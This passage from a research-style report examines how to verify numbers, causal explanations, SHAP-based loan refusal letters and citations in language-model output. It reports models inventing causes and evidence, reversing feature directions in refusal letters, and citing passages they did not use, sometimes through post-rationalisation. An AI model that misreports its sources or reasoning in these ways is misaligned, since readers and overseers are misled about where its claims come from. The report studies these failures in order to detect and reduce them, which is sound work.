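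Rajpurohit and colleagues asked the system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. Every number in the answer passed the check, but the figures belonged to AMD, another chipmaker. The system was an unfinished prototype that still read some of its data from a sample file about AMD. It made the same mistake with a question about Alphabet, Google's parent company. The check did not require a note to be about the company in the question.

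A developer could add that rule fairly easily, since a PCN record also includes its entity and period. It is harder for software to confirm that a phrase such as "the budget" matches the indicator in the record, because people can describe one indicator in many ways. SymGen has the same weakness. Its references were over 99% accurate in the basketball test, but the parser would have inserted a wrongly chosen value without raising an error.

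#### Whether anyone has evaluated it

Solatorio mentions "early experiments" in which models tagged numbers fairly reliably after prompting or light training, but gives no figures. The World Bank has since released the software in a public repository, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, and added it as an option to a chatbot for development statistics, documented in *Data AI Chatbot*. Neither the repository's main page nor the chatbot's introduction includes data on how often models tag their numbers or how often a verified number is wrong in context.

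The tagging rate matters because PCN depends on the model to tag its numbers. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* says that models can ignore the tagging instruction, but that the system treats this as an error. Under Solatorio's specification, an untagged number appears without a mark, so the reader has to notice that the mark is missing. The chatbot's documentation says "unverified" means that the model answered without data from its tools. That explanation can be wrong, because a model may copy a real value correctly but omit the tag.

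### Fixing the statements before the model writes

With SymGen or PCN, the model still chooses which findings to report and how strongly to state them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, remove most of that choice. Their method, claim-locked reporting, starts from the results of a finished statistical analysis and works as follows:

1. A claim builder turns the results into a ledger, which is a list of the statements that the report may make. Each entry gives the statement's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength. A statement without a source in the results never gets an entry.
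2. A risk auditor compares each entry with a fixed list of known problems in that field of research. It attaches warnings but doesn't change the ledger.
3. A policy controller acts on the warnings. It can weaken the permitted wording or exclude a statement, but it can't strengthen one.
4. A renderer, which is ordinary software, prints the numbers, tables, names and directions from the ledger.
5. The model writes short linking paragraphs, with instructions about what it must not say.

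The main example is a study of brain scans from 248 obese people and 180 people of normal weight. The scans show how closely activity in each pair of brain regions moves together. The 246 regions form 30,135 pairs, and the two groups differed significantly in 10,041 of them. When the researchers adjusted for body mass index (BMI), only 8 differences remained.

The collapse is not surprising, because the two groups were divided by BMI, so the group label explains little more once the analysis accounts for BMI. A report that said "obesity has an independent effect on 10,041 brain connections" would make an unjustified claim, even though the number is correct. A SymGen reference to the 10,041 would be accurate, and PCN would mark it as verified.

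The ledger prevents this by putting both results in one entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The analyses before and after adjustment for BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041; 8; a fall of 99.9% |
| Direction | The difference is absorbed after adjustment |
| Warning | The groups are defined by the variable used for adjustment |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden wording | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

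The renderer prints the 10,041 and the 8 together, so the report can't give the larger number alone.

For the budget table, the ledger would have entries for the revenue shortfall, unit sales and prices. It would have no entry for the competitor's launch, because nothing in the table supports it. The renderer might print "Revenue was $478,400, which was 4.32% below the budget of $500,000" and "Unit sales were 8% below budget". The model would only connect these statements.

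The model could still mention a competitor while doing so, because it is only instructed to avoid the forbidden wording. Four reviewers who didn't know which method had produced which text counted unsupported statements in extracts from the brain-scan reports. They found an average of 0.53 per extract with claim-locking, 1.65 when the model wrote freely and 2.33 with a template. Claim-locking is a large improvement, but the remaining errors mean that linking prose still needs checking.

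#### Results

Fan and colleagues compared claim-locking with six other methods on the brain scans and on 200 clinical trials from a public dataset, using models from Moonshot and DeepSeek. The closest competitor is a template that software prints after the model has chosen what goes in its slots.

One measure was reproducibility, the overlap between the numbers that appear when a system writes the same report more than once. If A and B are the sets of numbers in two versions, the overlap is

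J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose one version of the budget report contains 478,400, 4.32 and 8, and another contains 478,400, 8 and 18,400. Together they contain four different numbers and share two of them, so J is 50%.

For a subset of the trials, a reviewer also judged whether each report correctly stated the direction of the result (such as an increase or a decrease). The last column gives the share of reports that reversed the direction, excluding reports where the direction was unclear.

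| Method | Reproducibility, brain scans | Reproducibility, trials | Direction reversed, trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 32.3% | 74.7% | 12.0% |
| Model told to be faithful | 26.0% | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Fixed output format | 22.0% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Model must cite evidence blocks | 24.1% | 73.2% | 5.6% |
| Model revises its draft after a check | 15.2% | 74.8% | 10.1% |
| Template whose slots the model fills | 61.1% | 79.5% | 14.3% |
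| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Fan and colleagues note that a system that prints its numbers from a ledger is bound to be reproducible. The comparison with the template is more informative because software prints the numbers in both. The difference of 37.4 points on the brain scans therefore reflects how the content is chosen. The estimate is imprecise because each method produced only 20 reports (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 59.7 points).

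Fan and colleagues also added the parts of their system one at a time. When the model received the ledger but still wrote the numbers itself, reproducibility on the brain scans was 85.0%. Adding the renderer raised it to 98.0%. The risk auditor and policy controller added almost nothing to reproducibility but reduced overconfident sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

The reversed directions are the more worrying errors, because a reader who acts on one may choose the wrong treatment. The template did worst, with 17 reversals in 119 reports, even though software printed its contents. Claim-locking had none in 116. But the dataset already included the correct direction for every trial, and the claim-locked system carried it into the ledger, so the test doesn't show whether the system could work out a direction from a trial report. Fan and colleagues also left out trials that found no significant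 difference. Those may be the hardest to report faithfully, since a writer can be tempted to make a null result sound like an effect.

Claim-locking was also the fastest method in a comparison using DeepSeek's model on the brain-scan reports. The median report took 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free writing and 295 for a draft with a later check. With claim-locking, the model reads a short ledger instead of the full results, and it writes less. These times don't include setting up the system. Every new subject needs its own types of statement, list of names and list of risks. That work may be worthwhile for a monthly budget report but not for a one-off question.

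On the trials, an automatic check flagged numbers that had no match in the evidence. It raised an average of 0.23 flags per report for claim-locking, 0.11 for the template and 0.27 for free writing. Fan and colleagues then inspected the flags by hand. None of the 181 flags for claim-locking was an invented result, and nearly all were harmless mismatches, such as a detail about the trial that lay outside the evidence passage. They found invented results in 2.5% of the template's reports and 5.9% of the freely written ones.

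This recheck supports claim-locking, though it covered only numbers that the software had flagged. The software accepts any number within 5% of one in the evidence, so it would have accepted the budget sentence's 4.5% as a match for 4.32%. The rates for the other methods may therefore be too low, since a model that writes its own numbers can make such an error and the renderer can't. The human checks are still better evidence than two standard automatic faithfulness scores, one of which ranked claim-locking first and the other last.

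#### Why stable output may be wrong

High reproducibility shows that the numbers were set before the model wrote, but they can still be wrong. If the 9,200 units were a clerk's typo for 9,700, a claim-locked system would report the same false shortfall every time, and its reproducibility would be 100%.

A wrong figure in a ledger can be harder to notice than one in a freely written report. If someone generates a freely written report twice and gets two different figures, they know that at least one needs checking. With a ledger, the same wrong figure appears in both runs and in every other report that uses that entry. The time saved on checking numbers in the text should therefore go into checking the ledger.

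### Errors that enter before the writing

All three designs assume the source data is correct. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested the effect of incorrect data by altering one figure in the evidence a model used to answer questions about company filings. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but repeated answers agreed with each other about as often as before, so comparing them would not have revealed the errors. Checking answers against the altered evidence caught 35% of the wrong ones, and checking against the original passage caught 77%. With a stronger reasoning model, the two checks caught 68% and 90%.

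A check should therefore use a copy of the data that the model's system hasn't touched. For the budget table, that could mean comparing the 9,200 units with the invoices. Rajpurohit and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows the best case, because a correct original existed and they knew where it was. Checking the invoices won't help if they are wrong too.

A model can also leave out important figures. It could write "Prices were $52, above the planned $50, and recovered $18,400" without mentioning the shortfall. Every number would be accurate and could carry a check mark, but the manager would get the wrong impression. Claim-locking reduces this risk by letting whoever writes the ledger's rules decide what to report. They can require the total to appear whenever one of its parts does. But fixed rules cover only what someone anticipated. If a single large refund causes most of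 next quarter's shortfall and the rules have no entry for refunds, the report will always omit the refund.

Finally, each design needs evidence structured as fields or records, but much of the evidence for an explanation is prose. Suppose the sales director writes in an email, "We lost about 800 units after the launch." A person or a model has to turn that into a record before software can use it, and a model can misread the email just as it can misread a table. A record of "800 units lost" with a pointer to the email would let the software print the number correctly, but the record would also have to keep the word "about" and not change "after" to "because of".

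## Can an account of why a figure changed be supported by data?

The model's budget sentence contains two kinds of explanation. The claim that higher prices recovered $18,400 is mostly arithmetic, which anyone with the table can repeat. No calculation from the table can confirm the causal claim that a competitor's launch cut unit sales.

### Splitting the shortfall

Revenue is price times quantity, so accountants split a revenue variance into a volume effect and a price effect. One way is to value the missing units at the budget price, and the price rise on the units actually sold:

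- volume: (9,200 − 10,000) × $50 = −$40,000
- price: ($52 − $50) × 9,200 = +$18,400

These add up to the shortfall of $21,600. An accountant could instead value the missing units at the actual price and apply the price rise to the budgeted units. The total is the same, but each effect changes by $1,600, which is the extra $2 on the 800 missing units. A three-way split reports that amount separately as a joint effect, and a fourth method divides it equally between the two effects.

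| Convention | Volume | Price | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume at budget price, price at actual volume | −$40,000 | +$18,400 | |
| Volume at actual price, price at budget volume | −$41,600 | +$20,000 | |
| Three-way split | −$40,000 | +$20,000 | −$1,600 |
| Average of the first two | −$40,800 | +$19,200 | |

In *Budget Variance Analysis for Various Numbers and Combinations of Responsibility Centers*, Sorochuk, Wilck and Leemis (2023) describe the convention in the top row as the usual textbook one, but object that companies often use it without asking whether it suits them. They would use it when only the marketing department, which sets prices, is accountable for the result. If only the sales department is accountable, they would value volume at the actual price. If both or neither are, they would take the average.

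Sorochuk and colleagues also warn that managers who want pricing to look good will choose the textbook convention. That convention does favor pricing in their example, where price and quantity both rose. In the budget table, price and quantity moved in opposite directions, so pricing gets less credit under the textbook convention ($18,400 instead of $20,000).

The choice of convention can change which effect is larger. In an example from CAUL's *Variance Analysis*, an open textbook chapter, a recruitment business planned to fill 250 positions at 2,000 each. It filled 225 and earned 405,000, or 1,800 each. The textbook convention gives a loss of 50,000 from volume and 45,000 from price, and the opposite convention swaps the two figures. Price and volume were both 10% below plan, so calling either one "the main driver" in a model's explanation would reflect only the convention.

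A generated sentence therefore needs to state its convention. Otherwise a reader who calculates $20,000 will think $18,400 is a mistake. "Higher prices added $18,400 on the units sold" is enough. If software fills in the figures, a developer can put the convention in the field's definition and check that the effects add up to the total. The check would catch a sentence that combined −$40,000 with +$20,000 and left out the joint effect.

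The word "recovered" also suggests that the price rise helped, but Sorochuk and colleagues acknowledge that demand can depend on price. If the extra $2 drove away all 800 missing sales, the price rise recovered nothing and cost the company $21,600. The table fits that explanation as well as it fits a competitor's launch or a shortage of stock.

### What evidence could support the launch

What the model can write about the competitor depends on the evidence it has:

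| Evidence | Wording it could justify |
|---|---|
| The budget table alone | "Unit sales were 8% below budget. The table does not show why." |
| A dated announcement | "A competitor launched a product in May." |
| The announcement and weekly order records | "Orders fell in the weeks after a competitor's launch." |
| Notes of calls with customers | "Customers who had planned to buy 300 units said they had switched to the competitor." |
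| Sales in similar regions without the launch | "We estimate that the launch cost about 500 units." |

The 500 in the last row comes from an invented comparison. Suppose the company budgeted 5,000 units for the regions where the competitor launched and 5,000 for the others. It sold 4,350 in the launch regions and 4,850 elsewhere. The other regions missed their budget by 150 units without a launch. If the launch regions would have missed theirs by the same amount anyway, the launch reduced sales by 650 − 150 = 500 units, or 5% of the total budget. The model's sentence would still be wrong, because it attributes the whole 8% shortfall to the launch.

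That estimate depends on the two groups of regions being alike in other ways. It would be misleading if the company had raised prices only in the launch regions, or if the competitor had chosen regions where sales were already weakening. Customer notes are also limited, because they omit customers who leave without commenting.

Timing alone is weak evidence when the suspected cause is common. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports an example from software failures in a banking system. Memory-management logs from four servers looked abnormal in 82–87% of fault-free periods. When such logs appeared during a real incident, the server that wrote them was the cause only 8–15% of the time. Similarly, if at least one competitor launches a product almost every quarter, including quarters with good sales, a launch in a quarter when sales fell is weak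 evidence that it caused the fall.

*OR-License* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do operations research, includes rules for explaining differences between figures. An agent may name a cause only if it has causal evidence, and may call it the "main cause" only if it has evidence for ranking it above the others. It may mention a possible factor if it has some evidence for it and states what remains to be checked. It may not give an explanation that has no support, even with "possibly" in front of it.

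A company can also record how strong each explanation is before the model writes. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) proposes labelling every comment on a variance as a causal driver, supporting evidence or merely correlational, and attaching the source document and the approver's name. This labelling is untested, because the paper's benchmark contained no commentary. An approval shows only who accepted the explanation, so the company would still need something like the regional comparison. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents should inspect data and explain assumptions but leave causal conclusions to formal methods and human experts.

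### How often models invent causes

Published figures on how often budget commentary includes invented causes are hard to find. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) argues that language models tend to combine scattered financial signals into one coherent story, which may not match what happened in the market. The best measurements come from software operations, where researchers can compare a model's explanation with a known fault.

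Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested six open-weight models on failures in two online systems. For each failure, the models received the alerts and information about how the system's parts depended on one another, and had to give three ranked explanations. The best model named the right component and type of fault in one of its three explanations in 36% of cases for the simpler system and 9% for the larger one. Random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%.

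GPT-5 then checked 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 kinds of failure and found an average of about five per record. The most common group included made-up evidence, evidence too weak for the conclusion, events in the wrong order and unsupported causal links. The task probably encouraged some of these failures, since a model had to offer three explanations even if it had evidence for only one. The models were also fairly small, and leading models should do better.

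More data did not always help. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts about calls between services, accuracy often rose, because those alerts were numerous and drew attention away from more useful ones. A company that gives its model every available document to prevent invented causes could have the same problem.

An invented cause can also score well in an automatic test. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a file-upload service failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. A model correctly named file uploads but blamed a vague problem with a "backend service, API, or database". It still scored highly because the test counted words shared with the correct answer. Explanations often have the form "A due to B", and a model can earn most of the marks by describing A. The budget sentence has the same form, so a useful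 test of it would score the cause separately.

*AuditFraudBench* (2026) directly tests the ability to judge whether management's explanation of a change to a company's accounts is right, given the original and corrected versions. Comparing the two can expose an explanation that attributes the change to the wrong line, but it can't show whether an outside event caused the change.

### Reasons for a refused loan

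Suppose a lender's scoring model rejects an application and a language model writes the explanation. This case is easier than the budget in one respect, because the lender can change one detail of the application and run the scoring model again, whereas the company can't repeat its quarter without the competitor.

Lenders and researchers often start with a feature attribution, which is a list of how much each fact about the applicant moved the score. The most widely used method is SHAP. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a version that compares the applicant, x, with an approved reference applicant, r. Software replaces the reference applicant's details with the real applicant's one at a time and records each change in the score, f. It does this in every possible order and averages the results for each feature. The attributions φ then add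 up to the whole difference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(r)

The last row of the variance table uses the same calculation. If f is revenue, r is the budget and x is the actual result, the attributions are +$19,200 for price and −$40,800 for volume.

An explanation based on SHAP can fail because the prose misstates the attributions or because the attributions misrepresent how the scoring model behaves.

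#### When the prose misstates the attributions

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave language models each applicant's details, typical values for accepted applicants, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The resulting letter for one refused loan named the requested term of 48 months as the main problem, compared with an average of about 18 months for approved applicants, and said that the applicant's credit history had helped.

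In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), over 90% of a general audience found such letters convincing, and people who read them answered more comprehension questions correctly than those who saw only SHAP values. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to write explanations and another to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The explanations could score highly on all four, especially when the writing model had a few good examples to follow, but grading was difficult in complex fields.

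Models that score well on ordinary cases can still override the data. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, checked whether each explanation gave the right order of importance, direction and value for every feature. With correct SHAP tables, four language models got at least 96% of the directions right. The researchers then reversed all the signs, so a table might suggest that scoring goals hurt a football team's chance of an award. Models that followed the reversed table would have matched the original signs only about 4% of the time. The four models matched them 15–31% of the time, so they had often restored the direction that made sense.

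Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same problem with real attributions, in tests on loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. These are the percentages of directions that each model stated correctly:

| Model | Refused loans | All four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| Mistral Large | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8 | 76.2 |
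| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 71.2 |

In 86% of the errors, the language model presented something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the loan data, for example, having no checking account improved an applicant's score. This is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly.

For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, the three top features listed all pointed towards passing, so none of them supported the decision. This is probably because SHAP measures each feature's effect relative to a typical prediction, while the experiment assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted failure risk above 10%. An accurate explanation would have been that these features lowered the risk, but it was still above the threshold. Instead, two of the models invented problems, such as "challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class.

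Such errors can affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini treated one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases where it was an advantage. More women than men had experience in that range, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Because the error depends on experience, hiding the applicant's sex wouldn't fix it.

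Software can catch many of these mistakes because the correct direction is in the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a test on 100 explanations. A language model extracted the order, direction and value of each feature from every explanation, and ordinary software compared these details with the SHAP table. The language model then rewrote any explanation with an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty explanations fell from 30 to 3.

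The starting explanations were the worst of four batches, which left more room for improvement. The same checker also counted the remaining errors, so the total would leave out any it missed. This risk is probably small, since a similar checker in the study by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues caught all 60 explanations with deliberate errors. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also tried adding an agent to make the text flow better. At least 25 explanations then remained faulty, partly because this agent sometimes advised reversing a feature's effect to match common sense.

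These checks don't cover invented causes that the prompt itself asks for. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their models to suggest why each feature mattered, and one explanation was that fouls reduced a team's chance of an award because people dislike aggressive play. The SHAP table can show that fouls lowered the score, but not why. A lender that wants only supported claims should leave out the instruction to suggest reasons.

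#### When the attributions mislead

An explanation can match the SHAP table perfectly and still mislead a loan applicant. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives an example with two lending rules, in which an applicant asks for too much and earns too little.

| Application | Rule A: refuse if both are problems | Rule B: refuse if either is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | Approve | Approve |
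| Loan too large | Approve | Refuse |
| Income too low | Approve | Refuse |
| Both problems | Refuse | Refuse |

SHAP starts from an approved application and adds the two problems in both possible orders. The second problem added causes the refusal under rule A, and the first does under rule B. Each problem comes first in one order and second in the other, so both get an attribution of 0.5 under either rule. The explanation "Loan size and income counted equally" is therefore accurate under both rules. But the applicant needs to fix only one problem under rule A and both under rule B.

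The attributions also depend on choices that the explanation rarely mentions. A different reference applicant gives different results, and numbers that add up exactly don't show that the reference was suitable, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out. Grouping related features also changes the results. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) attributes 26.5% of one declined applicant's disadvantage to credit age with the features separate, and 30.2% with closely related features grouped.

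Several proofs show that this problem can occur even with well-chosen settings. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes classifiers for which Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Credit data often has correlated features, such as the numbers of credit inquiries in the past 12 and 24 months.

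Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model will behave. They don't show how often this happens with real lending models. They recommend deciding exactly what the explanation is for and then testing the model directly. For the applicant in the table, the lender could find out which rule applies by rerunning the application with a smaller loan, then with a higher income, and then with both.

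#### What US lenders must disclose

These errors also matter legally in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official commentary on scoring systems, which requires that reasons "relate only to those factors actually scored". The lender also can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. One purpose of these rules is to prevent discrimination, since a lender could otherwise give a harmless reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic.

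Neither the statute nor the regulation defines "principal reason" precisely, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). This leaves lenders some choice of method, but Regulation B requires them to give the actual reasons. A letter that cites an applicant's lack of a checking account, when not having one improved the score, would probably violate this rule. The false reason could also take the place of a real one, because notices usually list no more than four.

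The duty remains, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, has withdrawn some of its guidance. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists its circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) also lists a withdrawn circular on the proper use of the CFPB's sample notices. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the withdrawn documents.

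The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which remove the test for unintentional discriminatory effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special-purpose credit programmes. None concerns the reasons for a refusal.

An attribution may also be too broad for a notice. An applicant who is told only that the feature group "revolving credit" lowered the score still doesn't know whether the problem was a high balance or a low credit limit. The lender has to find that out from the scoring model before anyone writes the notice.

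For the 48-month loan, the lender could write "The length of the loan you requested lowered your score" if it had confirmed this by running the model with a shorter term. If the model approved the same application at 24 months, the letter could include that too. Neither result would support a claim that the applicant is more likely to repay a shorter loan, because the lender tested only how the model scores the application.

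## Does a citation show where a statement came from?

Researchers can test a citation by changing the passages that a language model receives and checking whether its answer or its citations change.

These tests are necessary because a model usually writes a citation after the statement it belongs to. The probability of the citation number is

p(citation | question, passages, statement)

Once the model has written "Berlin", it is more likely to cite a passage that mentions Berlin, whether it took the word from that passage or from parametric memory. It can therefore answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees, which is called post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design if a system adds them after finishing the answer, because the search for a source did not influence the answer.

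They also name two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds an irrelevant passage, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a few cited words from its answer to a different passage and asked again. In one case, the model had named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage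 too.

| Passage that received the words | Attempts | Original words came back | Model cited the planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This is a share of cases with planted text, not of Command R+'s ordinary citations, and it excludes cases in which the second answer no longer contained the original words. The 273 cases behind the figure are 39% of all 702 attempts.

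Wallat and colleagues assumed that the planted passage doesn't really contain the claim. To check this, they gave the model only that passage. They expected the model almost never to produce the original words, but it did in 14–21% of cases, compared with roughly 30–40% for passages it had originally cited. The model may have answered from memory, or the planted words may have worked as a hint.

### Adding a control

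Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Software chose the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence and added them to a passage that the sentence hadn't cited. Khan and Bhuyan then subtracted the rate at which the model would have cited that passage anyway:

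effect of planting = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | nothing planted)

The second term must be zero for passages that the model retrieved but did not cite for that sentence. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer. For passages from unrelated questions, the second term was 0.2%.

The control makes a large difference for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked such passages, so if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited them in 100% of cases without planting. The rate of 79–90% with planting therefore doesn't show post-rationalisation. This doesn't invalidate the 55% in Wallat's experiment, which counted only citations for the planted statement.

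The table shows the percentage of cases in which planting drew the citation to a retrieved but uncited passage. The last three models are search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
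| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The control doesn't account for how far these rates are below 57%, because it subtracts nothing from them. The number of citations allowed may be part of the reason. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the planted passage and keep the others. Khan and Bhuyan's models could cite the planted passage only by dropping the original one.

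Rewarding agents for correct answers brought no clear improvement. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model. But the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a modest improvement is possible. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches. Still, the result fits their training, in which a correct answer earned the same reward even if the agent cited the wrong passage.

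### What a moved citation proves

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, "Christmas with the Joker". The model gave essentially the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

The second citation is clearly bad, but that doesn't prove the first was unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and chosen the citation number by a cruder process, such as matching words. The first citation would then have named the true source, though partly by luck. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory may ignore the planted words and keep its original citation.

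Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions, since their prompt told it to answer only from the passages and one of the passages did contain the planted words. They did not inspect the flagged cases by hand to see how often this applies. They also always put the planted words at the end of the passage, where the words may attract more attention.

Planting therefore measures how easily matching words can produce a citation. A 14% rate is a good reason not to treat a citation as proof of origin, but it doesn't mean that 14% of the answers came from memory.

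### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the answer itself depends on the passages. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip it if it also appears in the question, because the model could read it there.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
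3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false value, count the claim as contextual, meaning that it came from the passages. If the answer keeps the original value, count the claim as parametric.

When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5 7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, it wrote 1967, which is wrong but faithful to the evidence.

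The table shows the share of claims that kept the remembered value, by how far the researchers moved the dates. They moved dates by 18–40 years by default and tested other distances on only two models.

| Model | 2–5 years | 18–40 years | 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | | 1.2% | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | | 6.5% | |
| Qwen2.5 3B | | 8.3% | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
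| Llama 3.1 8B | | 15.7% | |

The four largest models gave citations for 89–100% of their parametric claims, about the same as for their contextual claims. A reader therefore couldn't identify the parametric claims by looking for missing citations.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the 14B model gave a type of answer that the protocol was not designed for. It reported both the false value and the one it remembered, and added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual, and excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. This is probably the best response for a reader, because it reveals the conflict instead of giving only one value.

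#### The titles

Abbas and colleagues initially changed only the body of each passage, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. If the model gave 2016, the protocol counted the claim as parametric, even though the model could have read the year in the title.

The problem became apparent when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. Changing the titles as well, and skipping values that appeared in the question, reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Before the correction, all the rates were between 12% and 22%, which looked like a stable finding across models and datasets.

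#### The size of the change

The rate for Qwen2.5 7B is more than three times as high when the dates move by more than a century as when they move by a few years. A model that rejects an impossible date is using good judgement, and it may still have relied on the passage when the date was right. Abbas and colleagues therefore suggest that the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and that the smallest change comes closest to measuring where a statement came from.

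Replacing a value in the passage with a false one shows whether the model follows the passage or its memory when the two conflict. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it switched to the false value for 191 of them. Even a small change like this can't show where the original answer came from, because the passage and the model's memory often agreed in the first run, and the model may have used either or both.

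The rate also varied with the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four. All of these models are small, and the rates for leading models could be higher or lower.

### Why the entailment checkers failed

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment checkers, the usual tools for judging whether a passage supports a claim, could identify the parametric claims. They scored the checkers by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random parametric claim as more suspicious than a random contextual one. Four checkers averaged 0.532 across the six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

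In ordinary use, checking a claim against its cited passage can't detect post-rationalisation, where a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees. If the model's memory and the passage both give 1977, the claim passes the check whichever one the model used.

In this test, however, the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for 96.5% of the cited contextual claims but none of the 35 parametric ones. The parametric citations were therefore incorrect, unlike post-rationalised citations, which are correct but unfaithful. An accurate checker should have caught nearly all of the incorrect citations, and even a simple text search for the year would have worked. Instead, the checker gave the parametric claims a higher average entailment score than the contextual ones (0.329 compared with 0.214).

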